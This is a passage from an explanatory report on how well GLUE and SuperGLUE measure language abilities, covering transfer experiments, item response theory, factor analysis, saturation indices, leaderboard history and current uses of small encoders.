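| MNLI (inference) | +3.1 | +6.5 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.6 | +0.7 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | +2.6 | +1.1 | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
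| QQP (repeated questions) | −2.4 | −4.2 | +0.7 | −31.0 | −11.9 | −7.1 |
| CCG (grammatical tagging) | −18.2 | −8.1 | −20.7 | −12.2 | −6.1 | −9.9 |

Training first on film reviews raised the RTE score almost as much as training first on MNLI did. Eight of the 11 first tasks raised it, so a gain on RTE is poor evidence that the first task taught inference in particular. The small differences between these gains mean little, because the RTE development set has only 278 examples. The COPA development set has 100, so a 6-point change in its score reflects only six questions.

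A missing gain is even harder to interpret. Training on MNLI first had raised BERT's CB score by 7.9 points, but RoBERTa already scored 99.1 on CB without it, so it had almost no room to improve. Pruksachatkun and colleagues also trained RoBERTa twice in a row on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and its score fell by 1.6 points. A task needs the same abilities as itself, so the lack of a gain can't show that two tasks have nothing in common.

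The large losses probably come from damage during training. After training on QQP, RoBERTa's score for labelling parts of speech fell from 98.1 to 0.7, yet learning to spot repeated questions should not stop a model from recognising nouns. Pruksachatkun and colleagues report that some runs never scored above chance, and that QQP made this more common.

They also suspect that models forgot some of what they had learned in pretraining. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in hidden words, and scores on the target tasks rose and fell with scores on tests that resemble this, such as detecting whether someone had replaced a word in a sentence. Training on some first tasks may therefore have worked well mainly because it made the model forget little.

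Failed training runs can also produce false gains. On some small tests of grammar, RoBERTa often failed to learn anything unless it had trained on another task first. This earlier training raised the score on one of these tests by as much as 46 points, perhaps only because it made the next round of training more stable.

To find out which skills drove the real gains, Pruksachatkun and colleagues ran 25 narrow tests on every version of the model, such as identifying the tense of a verb or linking two mentions of the same person. Tests of meaning correlated more strongly with the target scores than most tests of grammar did, but no single skill stood out. Transfer can therefore show that two tasks have something useful in common without identifying it.

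### Placing models and questions on one scale

Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, starts from answers to individual questions instead of task scores. It estimates one ability for each model and three properties for each question. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is:

p = γⱼ + (1 − γⱼ) / (1 + e^(−αⱼ(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and γ, the guessing parameter, is the chance that a very weak model gets the question right. When θ equals β, the chance of a right answer is halfway between γ and 1. The discrimination, α, controls how quickly that chance rises with ability.

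Take two yes/no questions with a difficulty of 1 and a guessing parameter of 0.5.

| Discrimination | Model with ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 75% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 75% | 81% |

The questions are equally difficult, but the first is much better at separating the weakest model from the strongest.

*Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) applied this formula to 29 English datasets, seven of them from GLUE or SuperGLUE. The researchers tested 18 pretrained models at five stages of training each, which gave 90 answers to every question. Where the official test answers were private, they used half of the development set as a test set, so some of the samples are very small.

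| Dataset | Test examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9,824 | Low difficulty; hardly separated the best models |
| CB | 28 | Low difficulty; hardly separated the best models |
| RTE | 139 | Moderate discrimination |
| BoolQ | 1,635 | Many easy questions; about 56% had a guessing parameter above 0.5 |
| WiC | 319 | Relatively low discrimination |
| WSC | 52 | Relatively low discrimination |
| COPA | 50 | Relatively low discrimination |

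The results for MNLI and BoolQ rest on enough questions to be useful, but CB's 28 examples are too few to show much. In the most discriminating datasets, systems marked the answer in a passage. GLUE's version of SQuAD replaces this format with yes/no pairs. Vania and colleagues caution that the format may discriminate well because it allows many more possible answers, not because it tests understanding better.

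A question's difficulty on this scale may also depend on its answer rather than its language. The 20 hardest BoolQ questions all had the answer "no", and 19 of the 20 easiest had the more common answer, "yes". Weak models that nearly always answer "yes" would produce this pattern regardless of the questions' content. On MNLI, the 20 easiest examples were all neutral, while the hardest were a mixture of entailment and contradiction.

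This form of IRT can't show how many abilities a suite measures, because it gives each model a single ability score, θ. Suppose one model answers every pronoun question correctly and fails every inference question, and another does the reverse. If the two sets of questions are otherwise matched, both models get the same θ, although they have no skills in common. Vania and colleagues suggest that future versions give each model several abilities, which could group the datasets by skill.

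### Finding factors in a table of correlations

Factor analysis does allow for several abilities. It starts from the correlations between task scores across many models and looks for a smaller number of unobserved factors that could produce them. In the basic version that Kearns describes, a model's scores are:

x = Lf + e

Here x lists the model's scores on the tasks, f lists its strength on each factor, and e is the part of each score that the factors don't explain, including measurement error. The numbers in L, called loadings, show how strongly each task depends on each factor.

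Suppose a suite has two inference tasks and two pronoun tasks. All scores are standardized, and each task has a loading of 0.8 on the ability it requires. Two tasks that require the same ability then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

| Correlation between | One shared ability | Two unrelated abilities | Two related abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks of the same kind | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| An inference task and a pronoun task | 0.64 | 0 | 0.48 |

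In the last column, the two abilities themselves correlate at 0.75, and 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.48. The first two columns would be easy to tell apart in real data, but scores on language tasks usually look more like the last one.

Exactly the same correlations would arise if all four tasks needed one general ability, with a loading of about 0.69, and each kind of task also needed a narrower ability, with a loading of 0.4. Tasks of different kinds would correlate at 0.69² = 0.48, and tasks of the same kind at 0.48 + 0.4² = 0.64. Testing more models on these four tasks could never settle whether this structure, with three abilities, or the earlier one, with two, is right.

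### Rules for deciding how many factors to keep

Real correlations also contain noise, so researchers need a rule to decide which factors are large enough to count. Most rules use eigenvalues, which measure how much the scores vary in each of several independent directions. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tasks. In the example with two related abilities, they are 2.60, 0.68, 0.36 and 0.36. The largest reflects overall performance, and the next reflects the difference between inference and pronoun scores.

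| Rule | Which factors it keeps | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's rule | Those with an eigenvalue above 1 | One |
| Parallel analysis | Those with larger eigenvalues than random scores would produce | One |
| Share of variance, here 80% | As many as it takes to reach 80% of the total | Two |

Two of the rules yield one factor, although the example was built from two abilities. The result also depends on the number of tasks. With ten tasks of each kind and the same correlations, the second eigenvalue would be 1.96, and Kaiser's rule would keep two factors.

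Factor analysis can't separate an ability that only one task needs from the quirks of that task's dataset. This is a particular problem for a small suite such as SuperGLUE, which has one task on word senses and one on pronouns.

Published counts of abilities vary as much as the example suggests. Kearns describes studies by Ilić and Gignac (2024) and by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023). Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adds a study by Maimon and colleagues (2026). The table includes these studies and the results of Kearns and Zhu.

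| Study | Models | Tasks | Factors | How the researchers chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor and a narrower one | They specified structures by hand and tested how well they fitted |
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three | Parallel analysis |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight | Kaiser's rule and a share of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five | Parallel analysis |
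| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One | Parallel analysis |

These studies use task collections other than GLUE and SuperGLUE, so their counts don't show how many abilities those two suites measure. Maimon and colleagues had the most tasks and a fairly permissive pair of rules, which probably helps explain why they found the most factors. The rule can change the count even when the data are the same. On Zhu's 96 models, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis both keep one factor, while a criterion that balances fit against complexity selects four.

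Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These factors are tentative, because the analysis covered only 29 models and scored 0.70 on a measure of fit for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. They had classed bAbI in advance as deductive reasoning, but it grouped with comprehension, alongside reading questions and summarization. The reasoning factor included mathematics.

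Researchers name factors after looking at which tasks group together, and the names are often imprecise. When Zhu extracted three factors, one covered four tests of professional or practical computer work but also had a loading of 0.69 on a test of broad knowledge.

### How the choice of models creates correlations

A sample that mixes weak and strong models can make unrelated tasks look related. Here are invented scores for four models.

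| Model | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 30 | 40 |
| Small 2 | 40 | 30 |
| Large 1 | 70 | 80 |
| Large 2 | 80 | 70 |

Among models of the same size, the one better at A is worse at B, a correlation of −1. But across all four models, the correlation is +0.88. A factor analysis of the whole group would find a strong general factor that mostly reflects size.

Near-copies of the same model also affect the result. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. When Zhu kept only one version of each model, the largest factor's share of the tasks' shared variation rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

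Kearns measured the effect of model size on BIG-Bench Hard scores, using 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The benchmark is a set of difficult tasks that includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Scores on similar tasks tended to correlate more strongly. Two tasks about recalling details from lists correlated at 0.93, while a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at 0.11. But the average correlation was 0.64, so the models often ranked in a similar order even on tasks with little in common.

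Kearns then predicted each model's score on each task from its size, using the IRT formula with the logarithm of the model's parameter count in place of its ability. After Kearns subtracted these predictions from the actual scores, the average correlation between the remainders was 0.48. Model size therefore accounted for about a quarter of the original average correlation.

The remaining 0.48 may still include some effects of scale, because parameter count is only a rough measure of it. Two models of the same size can have very different amounts of training. Parameter count explained 52% of the variation in scores on the task it predicted best and 12% on the task it predicted worst.

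Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies is best explained as a stand-in for model size. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because changing the scale of the scores, rather than including model size, broke up the dominant factor. On the original scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which changes the scale and includes model size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. With the new scale but without model size, they accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%.

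The new scale stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range, so an improvement from 98% to 99% counts for much more than one from 50% to 51%. This is reasonable because a model can't improve on a perfect score. But a similar change had the opposite effect on Zhu's data, raising the largest factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The size of a general factor therefore depends partly on the units of the scores, as averages and rankings do.

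Parameter count alone also predicted scores poorly. Kearns left out each task in turn and predicted the strongest models' scores on it. The average squared error was 3.56 with parameter count alone, and adding factors estimated from the other 18 tasks reduced it to 1.16.

### One factor by one test and several by another

Zhu studied much newer models, using a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The data cover 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model with a particular setting, such as how much reasoning it may do before answering. Four benchmarks test work-like tasks, such as handling requests in a bank, and the other eight cover areas such as science, programming and following instructions. Zhu's main tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

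The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, and the second was 0.91. The second was below the 1.57 threshold from parallel analysis, so Zhu's rule kept only one factor.

Developers often don't publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu used release date instead. Newer models did better on nearly everything, and release date explained about half of the variation in the largest factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the size of this drop is very uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33.

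Zhu then tested whether several factors would predict scores better than one overall average. To predict scores on one benchmark, Zhu summarized the other 11 as either a single average or three factors, then checked the predictions only on models not used to fit them. On the four work-like benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation in scores and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it was slightly larger on the other eight benchmarks.

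The two findings are compatible, because a second ability can be too weak to pass a rule based on eigenvalues and still be useful for prediction. In the earlier example with two inference tasks and two pronoun tasks, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis kept only one factor. When predicting models' scores on one of the inference tasks, a plain average of the other three scores explains 41% of the variation. Giving more weight to the other inference task raises this to 46%.

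The advantage of several factors in Zhu's study depends on the prediction method. It appeared with both methods that add up weighted scores, but two methods based on decision trees did worse with three factors than with one average, and this loss was much larger than the gain from the other methods. Zhu gives more weight to the gain because the tree methods were less accurate overall, which is reasonable with only 96 models. The gain would be more convincing if it held up on another leaderboard.

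The test also doesn't show that the work-like benchmarks measure an ability of their own. The 11 benchmarks used for each prediction included the other three work-like ones, and Zhu did not leave out all four together.

### Correlated scores and mechanisms inside a model

A factor describes how models differ from one another and need not correspond to anything inside a single model. For example, a developer with a larger budget might buy more code and more legal documents as training data. Its models would then be better at both programming and law, even if they used separate parameters for the two. Across many developers, programming and law scores would correlate, and a factor analysis would find what looked like a shared ability.

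The estimated number of abilities can also be too low. Correlations depend on differences between models, so an ability that every model has to the same degree does not affect them. For example, every SuperGLUE task requires a model to make sense of English sentences, but if all the models in a sample do this equally well, no factor will represent that ability.

Comparing versions of the same model removes some of these problems. Pruksachatkun and colleagues' versions of RoBERTa had the same size and pretraining, and differed only in their later training. Across these versions, scores on BoolQ, MultiRC and RTE rose and fell together. So did scores on ReCoRD, CommonsenseQA and Cosmos QA, which all require everyday knowledge.

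These groupings are some evidence about what SuperGLUE's tasks share, but forgetting could also produce them. No first task raised the score on ReCoRD, CommonsenseQA or Cosmos QA by more than 0.4 points, while three first tasks lowered the scores on all of them by 6 to 12 points. The correlation among these datasets therefore mostly shows that the same kinds of training lowered their scores. General damage to the model could cause that even if no skill is specific to these three datasets.

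Kearns acknowledges that factor analysis can't establish causes, and suggests intervening on the circuits inside a model. Researchers could, for example, disable a small part of a network and retest it on every task. If only its scores on the inference and pronoun tasks fell, that would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism than any correlation between models. If every score fell, they might have broken something that all the tasks need.

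### How often benchmark makers check what they measure

Few benchmark papers go this far. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity. This count was fairly generous, since it included papers that justified their benchmark by arguing that its tasks came from real work. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others meant to measure something similar, which is the minimum needed to check whether the scores agree.

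Bean and colleagues found that about 61% of the benchmarks they reviewed were meant to measure an ability with several parts. They recommend measuring each part separately, so that a single score doesn't hide which parts a model lacks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether models rank differently on two tasks because the tasks require different abilities or because of chance.

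## Deciding whether a suite can still tell models apart

Rankings, transfer experiments and factor analysis depend on differences between scores. On GLUE and SuperGLUE, the differences between the best systems shrank to a fraction of a point within about three years of each suite's release. Whether the suites are still useful depends on which models are being compared and whether the remaining differences are larger than chance would produce.

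### How the scores rose

| Date | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 70.0 (best baseline), 72.8 (GPT), 80.2 (BERT) | – |
| Mid-2019 | 88.4 (XLNet) | 71.5 (BERT++) |
| January 2021 | 90.8 (DeBERTa) | 90.2 (T5 + Meena), 90.3 (DeBERTa) |
| January 2022 | 91.3 (Vega v1) | – |
| October 2022 | – | 91.3 (VEGA v2) |
| People | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The pretrained model XLNet passed the human average on GLUE little more than a year after the benchmark's release. Wang and colleagues report that systems had by then overtaken people on four of the nine tasks. Baidu's ERNIE was the first to score above 90 on GLUE, according to MIT Technology Review's *Baidu has a new trick for teaching AI the meaning of language*.

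The best SuperGLUE baseline scored 18 points below people. RoBERTa later reached 84.6 and T5 reached 89.3. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, dates Google's 90.2 to 5 January 2021 and DeBERTa's 90.3 to the following day. The DeBERTa score came from an ensemble, which combines the answers of several trained models. Microsoft reports 89.9 for a single DeBERTa model, only 0.1 points above people.

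A few small tasks accounted for much of the rise on both suites. The GLUE baseline with ELMo and attention averaged 66.5, and BERT's gains over it on CoLA (25.5 points) and RTE (19.7 points) added 5 points to the average. WNLI added nothing, because both systems scored the same as a fixed guess. But between BERT and XLNet, the best WNLI score rose from 65.1 to 90.4 and the best RTE score from 70.1 to 86.3. Those two gains add 4.6 points to a nine-task average, more than half of the total rise. The same two tasks accounted for about half of the further rise to Vega v1's 91.3.

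Scores on QQP, the duplicate-question task, rose little, from BERT's average of 80.7 on the task's two metrics to Vega v1's 83.9. Progress on MNLI was also slow. Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining* lists MNLI and RTE as the last two GLUE tasks on which a system matched people. The paper's model, Turing NLR v5, scored 92.5 on MNLI against 92.4 for people, but people still scored higher on the genres absent from the training set, 92.8 to 92.4.

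On SuperGLUE, scores rose most on the pronoun task, WSC, from 64.3 for BERT++ to 98.6 for VEGA v2. That gain added 4.3 points to the average, compared with 3.2 from COPA and only 1.0 from the word-sense task, WiC.

### When a few answers decide the order

*Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows the top of the GLUE leaderboard as of 1 January 2022. Nine systems scored between 90.3 and 91.3, with the paper's own system, Vega v1, first and T5 ninth. On WNLI, Vega v1 scored 97.9 and T5 scored 94.5. That difference is five answers out of 146, and it accounts for 0.4 of the 1.0 points between the two systems' overall scores.

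Vega v1's three extra right answers on WNLI also decided first place, because they added 0.2 points to its overall score and it led Turing NLR v5 by only 0.1. For this task, Zhong and colleagues had the system label the test examples itself and then train on those labels along with the training set. SuperGLUE's rules forbid any use of the test examples in development. The technique may have helped the system with these 146 problems without improving its ability to interpret pronouns in general.

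Zhong and colleagues describe Vega v1 as the first system to beat people on WNLI, but their table includes another system above the human score of 95.9. The test is so small that only an answer or two separates a system that beats people from one slightly behind them.

### Spread compared with sampling error

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as "the loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models". A benchmark is saturated if it meets two conditions:

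- The scores of the best models are too close to distinguish statistically.
- Those scores are near the highest that the benchmark allows.

If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. The best models may all be stuck at 40% because they share a weakness, and a new kind of model could still score higher. The definition doesn't mention human scores, since a test can still rank models that all outscore humans.

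To measure saturation, they take the highest score s₁, the fifth-highest score s₅ and the number of test examples n:

- SE(s)² = s × (1 − s) / √n
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)
- saturation index = e^(−R²)

R compares the gap between the models with the gap that chance could produce. The index is 1 if the scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 language benchmarks they studied, 29 reached that level and 14 reached 0.9.

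Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n where the ordinary standard error formula divides by n, so that a few very large test sets don't dominate the results. This makes the error much larger, because BoolQ's 3,245 test examples, for instance, count as only 57. The table applies both formulas to the task scores of the five leading SuperGLUE systems of 2022, which Declerck and colleagues reprint. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of the five scores, and the fourth column divides it by its ordinary standard error.

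| Task | Test examples | Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 1,400 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| WSC | 146 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| COPA | 500 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ | 3,245 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

Five equally good systems would still get different scores by chance. If their errors were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 1.6 standard errors of the difference between two scores, and it would exceed 2.7 about one time in 20. Chance alone could therefore explain the gaps on WiC and WSC. RTE clearly separates the systems, while COPA and BoolQ are borderline.

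Neither version of the index matches this reading. With √n, BoolQ looks more saturated than WSC, even though BoolQ's scores are better evidence of a real difference. WSC looks fairly unsaturated with n, but its scores are compatible with no difference. For a single benchmark, the gap between scores, measured in ordinary standard errors, is easier to interpret than either index. It is also cautious, because systems that answer the same questions tend to make some of the same mistakes, so comparing their answers directly can detect smaller differences.

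Akhtar and colleagues sorted benchmarks into five saturation categories. When they replaced √n with n in their formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Their data are therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more test examples were less saturated, but this is partly a result of their formula, in which a larger n lowers the index for any given gap. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the more consistent predictors when they analysed all the factors together. Private test sets didn't seem to reduce saturation,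 but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them, too few to support general advice.

### Distance from the ceiling

A model that always answers correctly will score below 100% on a test with wrong labels. Akhtar and colleagues had no estimates of label errors for their benchmarks, so they used the best score so far as the ceiling. This puts the best model at the ceiling by definition, so their index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The top models had similar scores on each of the 29 benchmarks, but some of these benchmarks may still leave room for better models.

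On WiC, the five leading systems scored between 77.1 and 77.7, and people scored 80.0. If most of the remaining errors are disputed labels, like those that divided the volunteers in Copenhagen, the task is saturated. If the labels are mostly sound, all five systems had the same difficulty with word senses, and the task has only stagnated. To find out, researchers could ask several careful readers to relabel a few hundred examples and then check how many of the systems' "errors" were correct answers.

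The same check can expose a flawed benchmark in other fields. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which scores had levelled off. OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's automated tests rejected working solutions.

A human score isn't a reliable ceiling either. In the 2020 talk *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman points out that the answers to some examples are a matter of opinion, and that a trained model is probably better than a person at predicting the most common human answer. A model can therefore outscore a careful reader by learning how annotators usually respond to ambiguous sentences.

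A model can reach the ceiling of a suite without mastering the skills behind it. T5 came within half a point of the human average on SuperGLUE, yet Bowman reports a 10-point gap on the diagnostic set. In one pair, the model must decide whether "I ate pizza with some friends" entails "I ate some friends", and in another, whether "I ate pizza with olives" entails "I ate olives". The sentences have the same form, so the model has to work out what "with" means in each.

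### Whether the order holds on fresh examples

If a difference between models reflects a skill, the models should rank in a similar order on new examples of the same task. MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, allows a small check because it has two test sets, one with genres from the training data and one with new genres. The top nine systems on the GLUE leaderboard in January 2022 were within 1.3 points of each other on the first set, but their order was nearly the same on both. Turing NLR v5 ranked first on both, the same four systems took the last four places in the same order, and the rank correlation was 0.91.

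MNLI could still rank the nine systems in 2022, even though most were close to the human score. Each of its test sets has nearly 10,000 examples, so chance moves a score by only about 0.3 points. WNLI's test set has only 146, and four of the nine systems had the same score on it.

However, crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both MNLI sets under the same instructions, so a system that had learned their habits would do well on both. A second dataset collected in a different way, as Schlangen proposes, would be a stricter check.

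### Fine-tuned and prompted scores

GPT-3 scored between 71 and 72 on SuperGLUE in 2020, about the same as BERT++, but this does not show that the models were equally capable. BERT++ had trained on thousands of labelled examples for most tasks, while GPT-3 had no fine-tuning and had to infer each task from a few dozen worked examples in its prompt. The benchmark therefore measured how well BERT++ could learn the datasets after pretraining and how well GPT-3 could do the tasks with almost no preparation.

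The gap between prompting and fine-tuning also varies by task. Declerck and colleagues cite 2023 tests in which ChatGPT, with no examples, scored 86.8 on BoolQ and 64.6 on WiC, while the fine-tuned VEGA v2 scored 90.5 and 77.4. BoolQ's yes/no questions need little explanation, which may explain why the gap there is only 3.7 points. WiC answers depend on where a dictionary separates one sense of a word from another. A fine-tuned system can learn this dataset's distinctions from the 6,000 training examples, but a prompted system has to guess them. The 12.8-point gap on WiC may therefore reflect the dataset's conventions more than a poor grasp of vocabulary.

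The ChatGPT scores are three years old and current models are far stronger, so the scores are useful only for illustrating the two methods.

Whether a model appears to improve can depend on whether it is prompted or fine-tuned. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) tested copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, saved at several points during pretraining, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each copy was tested first with five worked examples and then after further training on the question format. Later copies scored higher with the worked examples, but after the further training, scores levelled off early in pretraining. Some of the improvement in the first test may therefore have been in handling the format, which the further training taught all the copies.

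Fine-tuned scores are more relevant when choosing a model to fine-tune for one narrow job, and prompted scores when choosing one that will follow new instructions every day.

### Who still uses the suites

GLUE is still a standard test for small encoders, the family of models that includes BERT. An encoder reads a whole text at once and turns it into numbers that a classifier or search engine can use. Companies run encoders on huge volumes of text because they are much cheaper than large chat models. Park and colleagues list searching documents and filtering training data among the uses of encoders. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) add in *ModernELECTRA* that the smallest encoders run on ordinary processors and portable devices.

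The table gives GLUE averages and scores on BEIR, a collection of search tests. Developers usually calculate these GLUE averages on the development sets, so the averages are not comparable with the leaderboard scores or the human score of 87.1.

| Encoder | GLUE | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (2018) | 84.7 | 38.9 |
| RoBERTa-base (2019) | 86.4 | – |
| DeBERTaV3-base (2021) | 88.1 | 20.2 |
| ModernBERT-base (2024) | 88.4 | 41.6 |
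| EdgeCoder-31M (2026) | 86.0 | – |
| UltraBERT (2026) | 91.0 | 47.7 |

GLUE is most informative for the smallest models. Shtopko and colleagues, who built EdgeCoder, cite a family of encoders that all trained on the same data. Each doubling between 17 and 68 million parameters added about 4 GLUE points, while going from 400 million to a billion parameters added 0.8 points. A suite can therefore be close to saturated for large encoders and still separate small ones easily.

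The model with the higher GLUE average can also be the wrong one for a job. DeBERTaV3-base beats BERT-base by 3.4 points on GLUE but scores about half as much on BEIR, a search benchmark. Shtopko and colleagues blame its pretraining, in which the model only had to detect which words a program had replaced. That task prepares a model well for classification but does little to make it keep a record of what each word was, which search depends on. GLUE's classification tasks don't reveal this weakness.

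Park and colleagues found a similar conflict in BERT-style pretraining, which hides some of the words in a text and trains the model to restore them. Hiding fewer words improved GLUE scores, but hiding more improved search. A 150-million-parameter model scored 89.5 on GLUE when trained with 6% of words hidden, compared with 88.3 when 30% were hidden. The best score on BEIR, a search benchmark, was 45.0 and came from hiding 50%. They then trained one model on a mix of texts with few or many words hidden, using a separate output layer for each kind, and it scored 89.4 on GLUE and 45.1 on BEIR.

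In these experiments, with 30% of words hidden, GLUE scores stopped rising after 1 to 2 trillion tokens of training, although the model kept getting better at restoring words. Hiding fewer words raised the score, so the limit came from the training method, and GLUE still had room for higher scores.

BabyLM, a yearly competition, uses the suites to study how much a model can learn from roughly as much language as a child hears. Entrants in its main tracks train models on no more than 100 million words, so scores near the ceiling are not a concern. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, a 2026 entry, lists the seven tasks on which entrants fine-tune: BoolQ, MultiRC, RTE, WSC, MRPC, QQP and MNLI.

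BabyLM combines these with tests that need no fine-tuning. One checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) explains that the organisers also release hidden tasks shortly before the deadline. Entrants can't design a model around a task they haven't seen, so results on the hidden tasks are better evidence of general learning than results on the seven familiar ones.

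Researchers have built similar tests in other languages. *TabiBERT* (2025) introduced a unified benchmark and a new encoder for Turkish. For Latvian, EuroEval recently added datasets on reading, sentiment, grammar and names, but *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) notes that no unified benchmark or leaderboard existed. Translating GLUE would be quicker, but translation can change what an example tests, as it did when the Spanish bAbI stories translated "football", meaning the ball, as the sport. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) therefore tests a French model on 1,761 sentence pairs from a Quebec grammar resource. Twelve native speakers annotated the pairs, which cover 20 phenomena of Quebec French.

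### Replacing a saturated suite

The most direct response is to find harder tasks, as SuperGLUE did. It restored an 18-point gap between the best baseline and people, but systems closed that gap in under two years. Harder tasks also tend to mix more skills, which makes failures harder to explain. A wrong answer on MultiRC, for example, may come from losing track of a person, failing to combine two sentences or misjudging what counts as a complete answer.

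BIG-bench, from 2022, took the opposite approach and covered a broad range of tasks. Hundreds of researchers contributed more than 200, from logic puzzles to recognising sarcasm. With so many tasks, a developer gains little by training for any one of them, and there are more chances to find a model's weaknesses. But an average over 200 unrelated tasks is even less informative about a particular skill than an average over eight, and many skills still depend on a single small dataset. Running all the tasks is also expensive. Akhtar and colleagues left BIG-bench out of their study because it lacked sufficiently current leaderboard data.

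A neglected leaderboard can also hide saturation. If developers stop submitting their newest models, the top five will include older, weaker ones, and the gap between their scores will make it look as if the test can still tell the best models apart.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Stanford researchers released in the same year, supplements accuracy on each task with measurements such as calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and robustness to changes like spelling mistakes. Two models with equal accuracy on BoolQ may differ greatly once the questions contain typos. These measurements show how dependable a model's performance is, but don't identify the skill behind it. If the original questions allow a shortcut, a model may use it just as reliably when the spelling changes.

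Dynabench, introduced in 2021, collects new test examples in rounds. Annotators see a current model's answers and write examples that it gets wrong, for tasks such as inference, question answering and sentiment. Another round can begin once developers have improved their models. The examples target real weaknesses, and existing models can't have trained on them because they are new. But Declerck and colleagues warn that annotators may concentrate on a few quirks of one model and give rare cases too much weight. Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare, because the mix of skills tested changes with the model that annotators are trying to fool.

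Bowman's warning against choosing test examples by a model's mistakes applies to Dynabench too. Frequent new rounds reduce the risk but are hard to organise. Bowman also considers giving models few or no training examples. This rewards what models learned in pretraining but may not match their intended use.

Bowman's last proposal is a very large set of difficult examples with answers clear enough for people to get more than 99% right. With 100,000 test examples, two models that score 99.0% and 99.2% would be more than four standard errors apart. On WSC's 146 examples, the same difference would amount to less than one answer. Bowman calls this feasible but slow, expensive and risky to build. The dataset would keep distinguishing between models long after they passed people, but it would show which skills a model lacks only if its makers labelled each example with the skills it requires.
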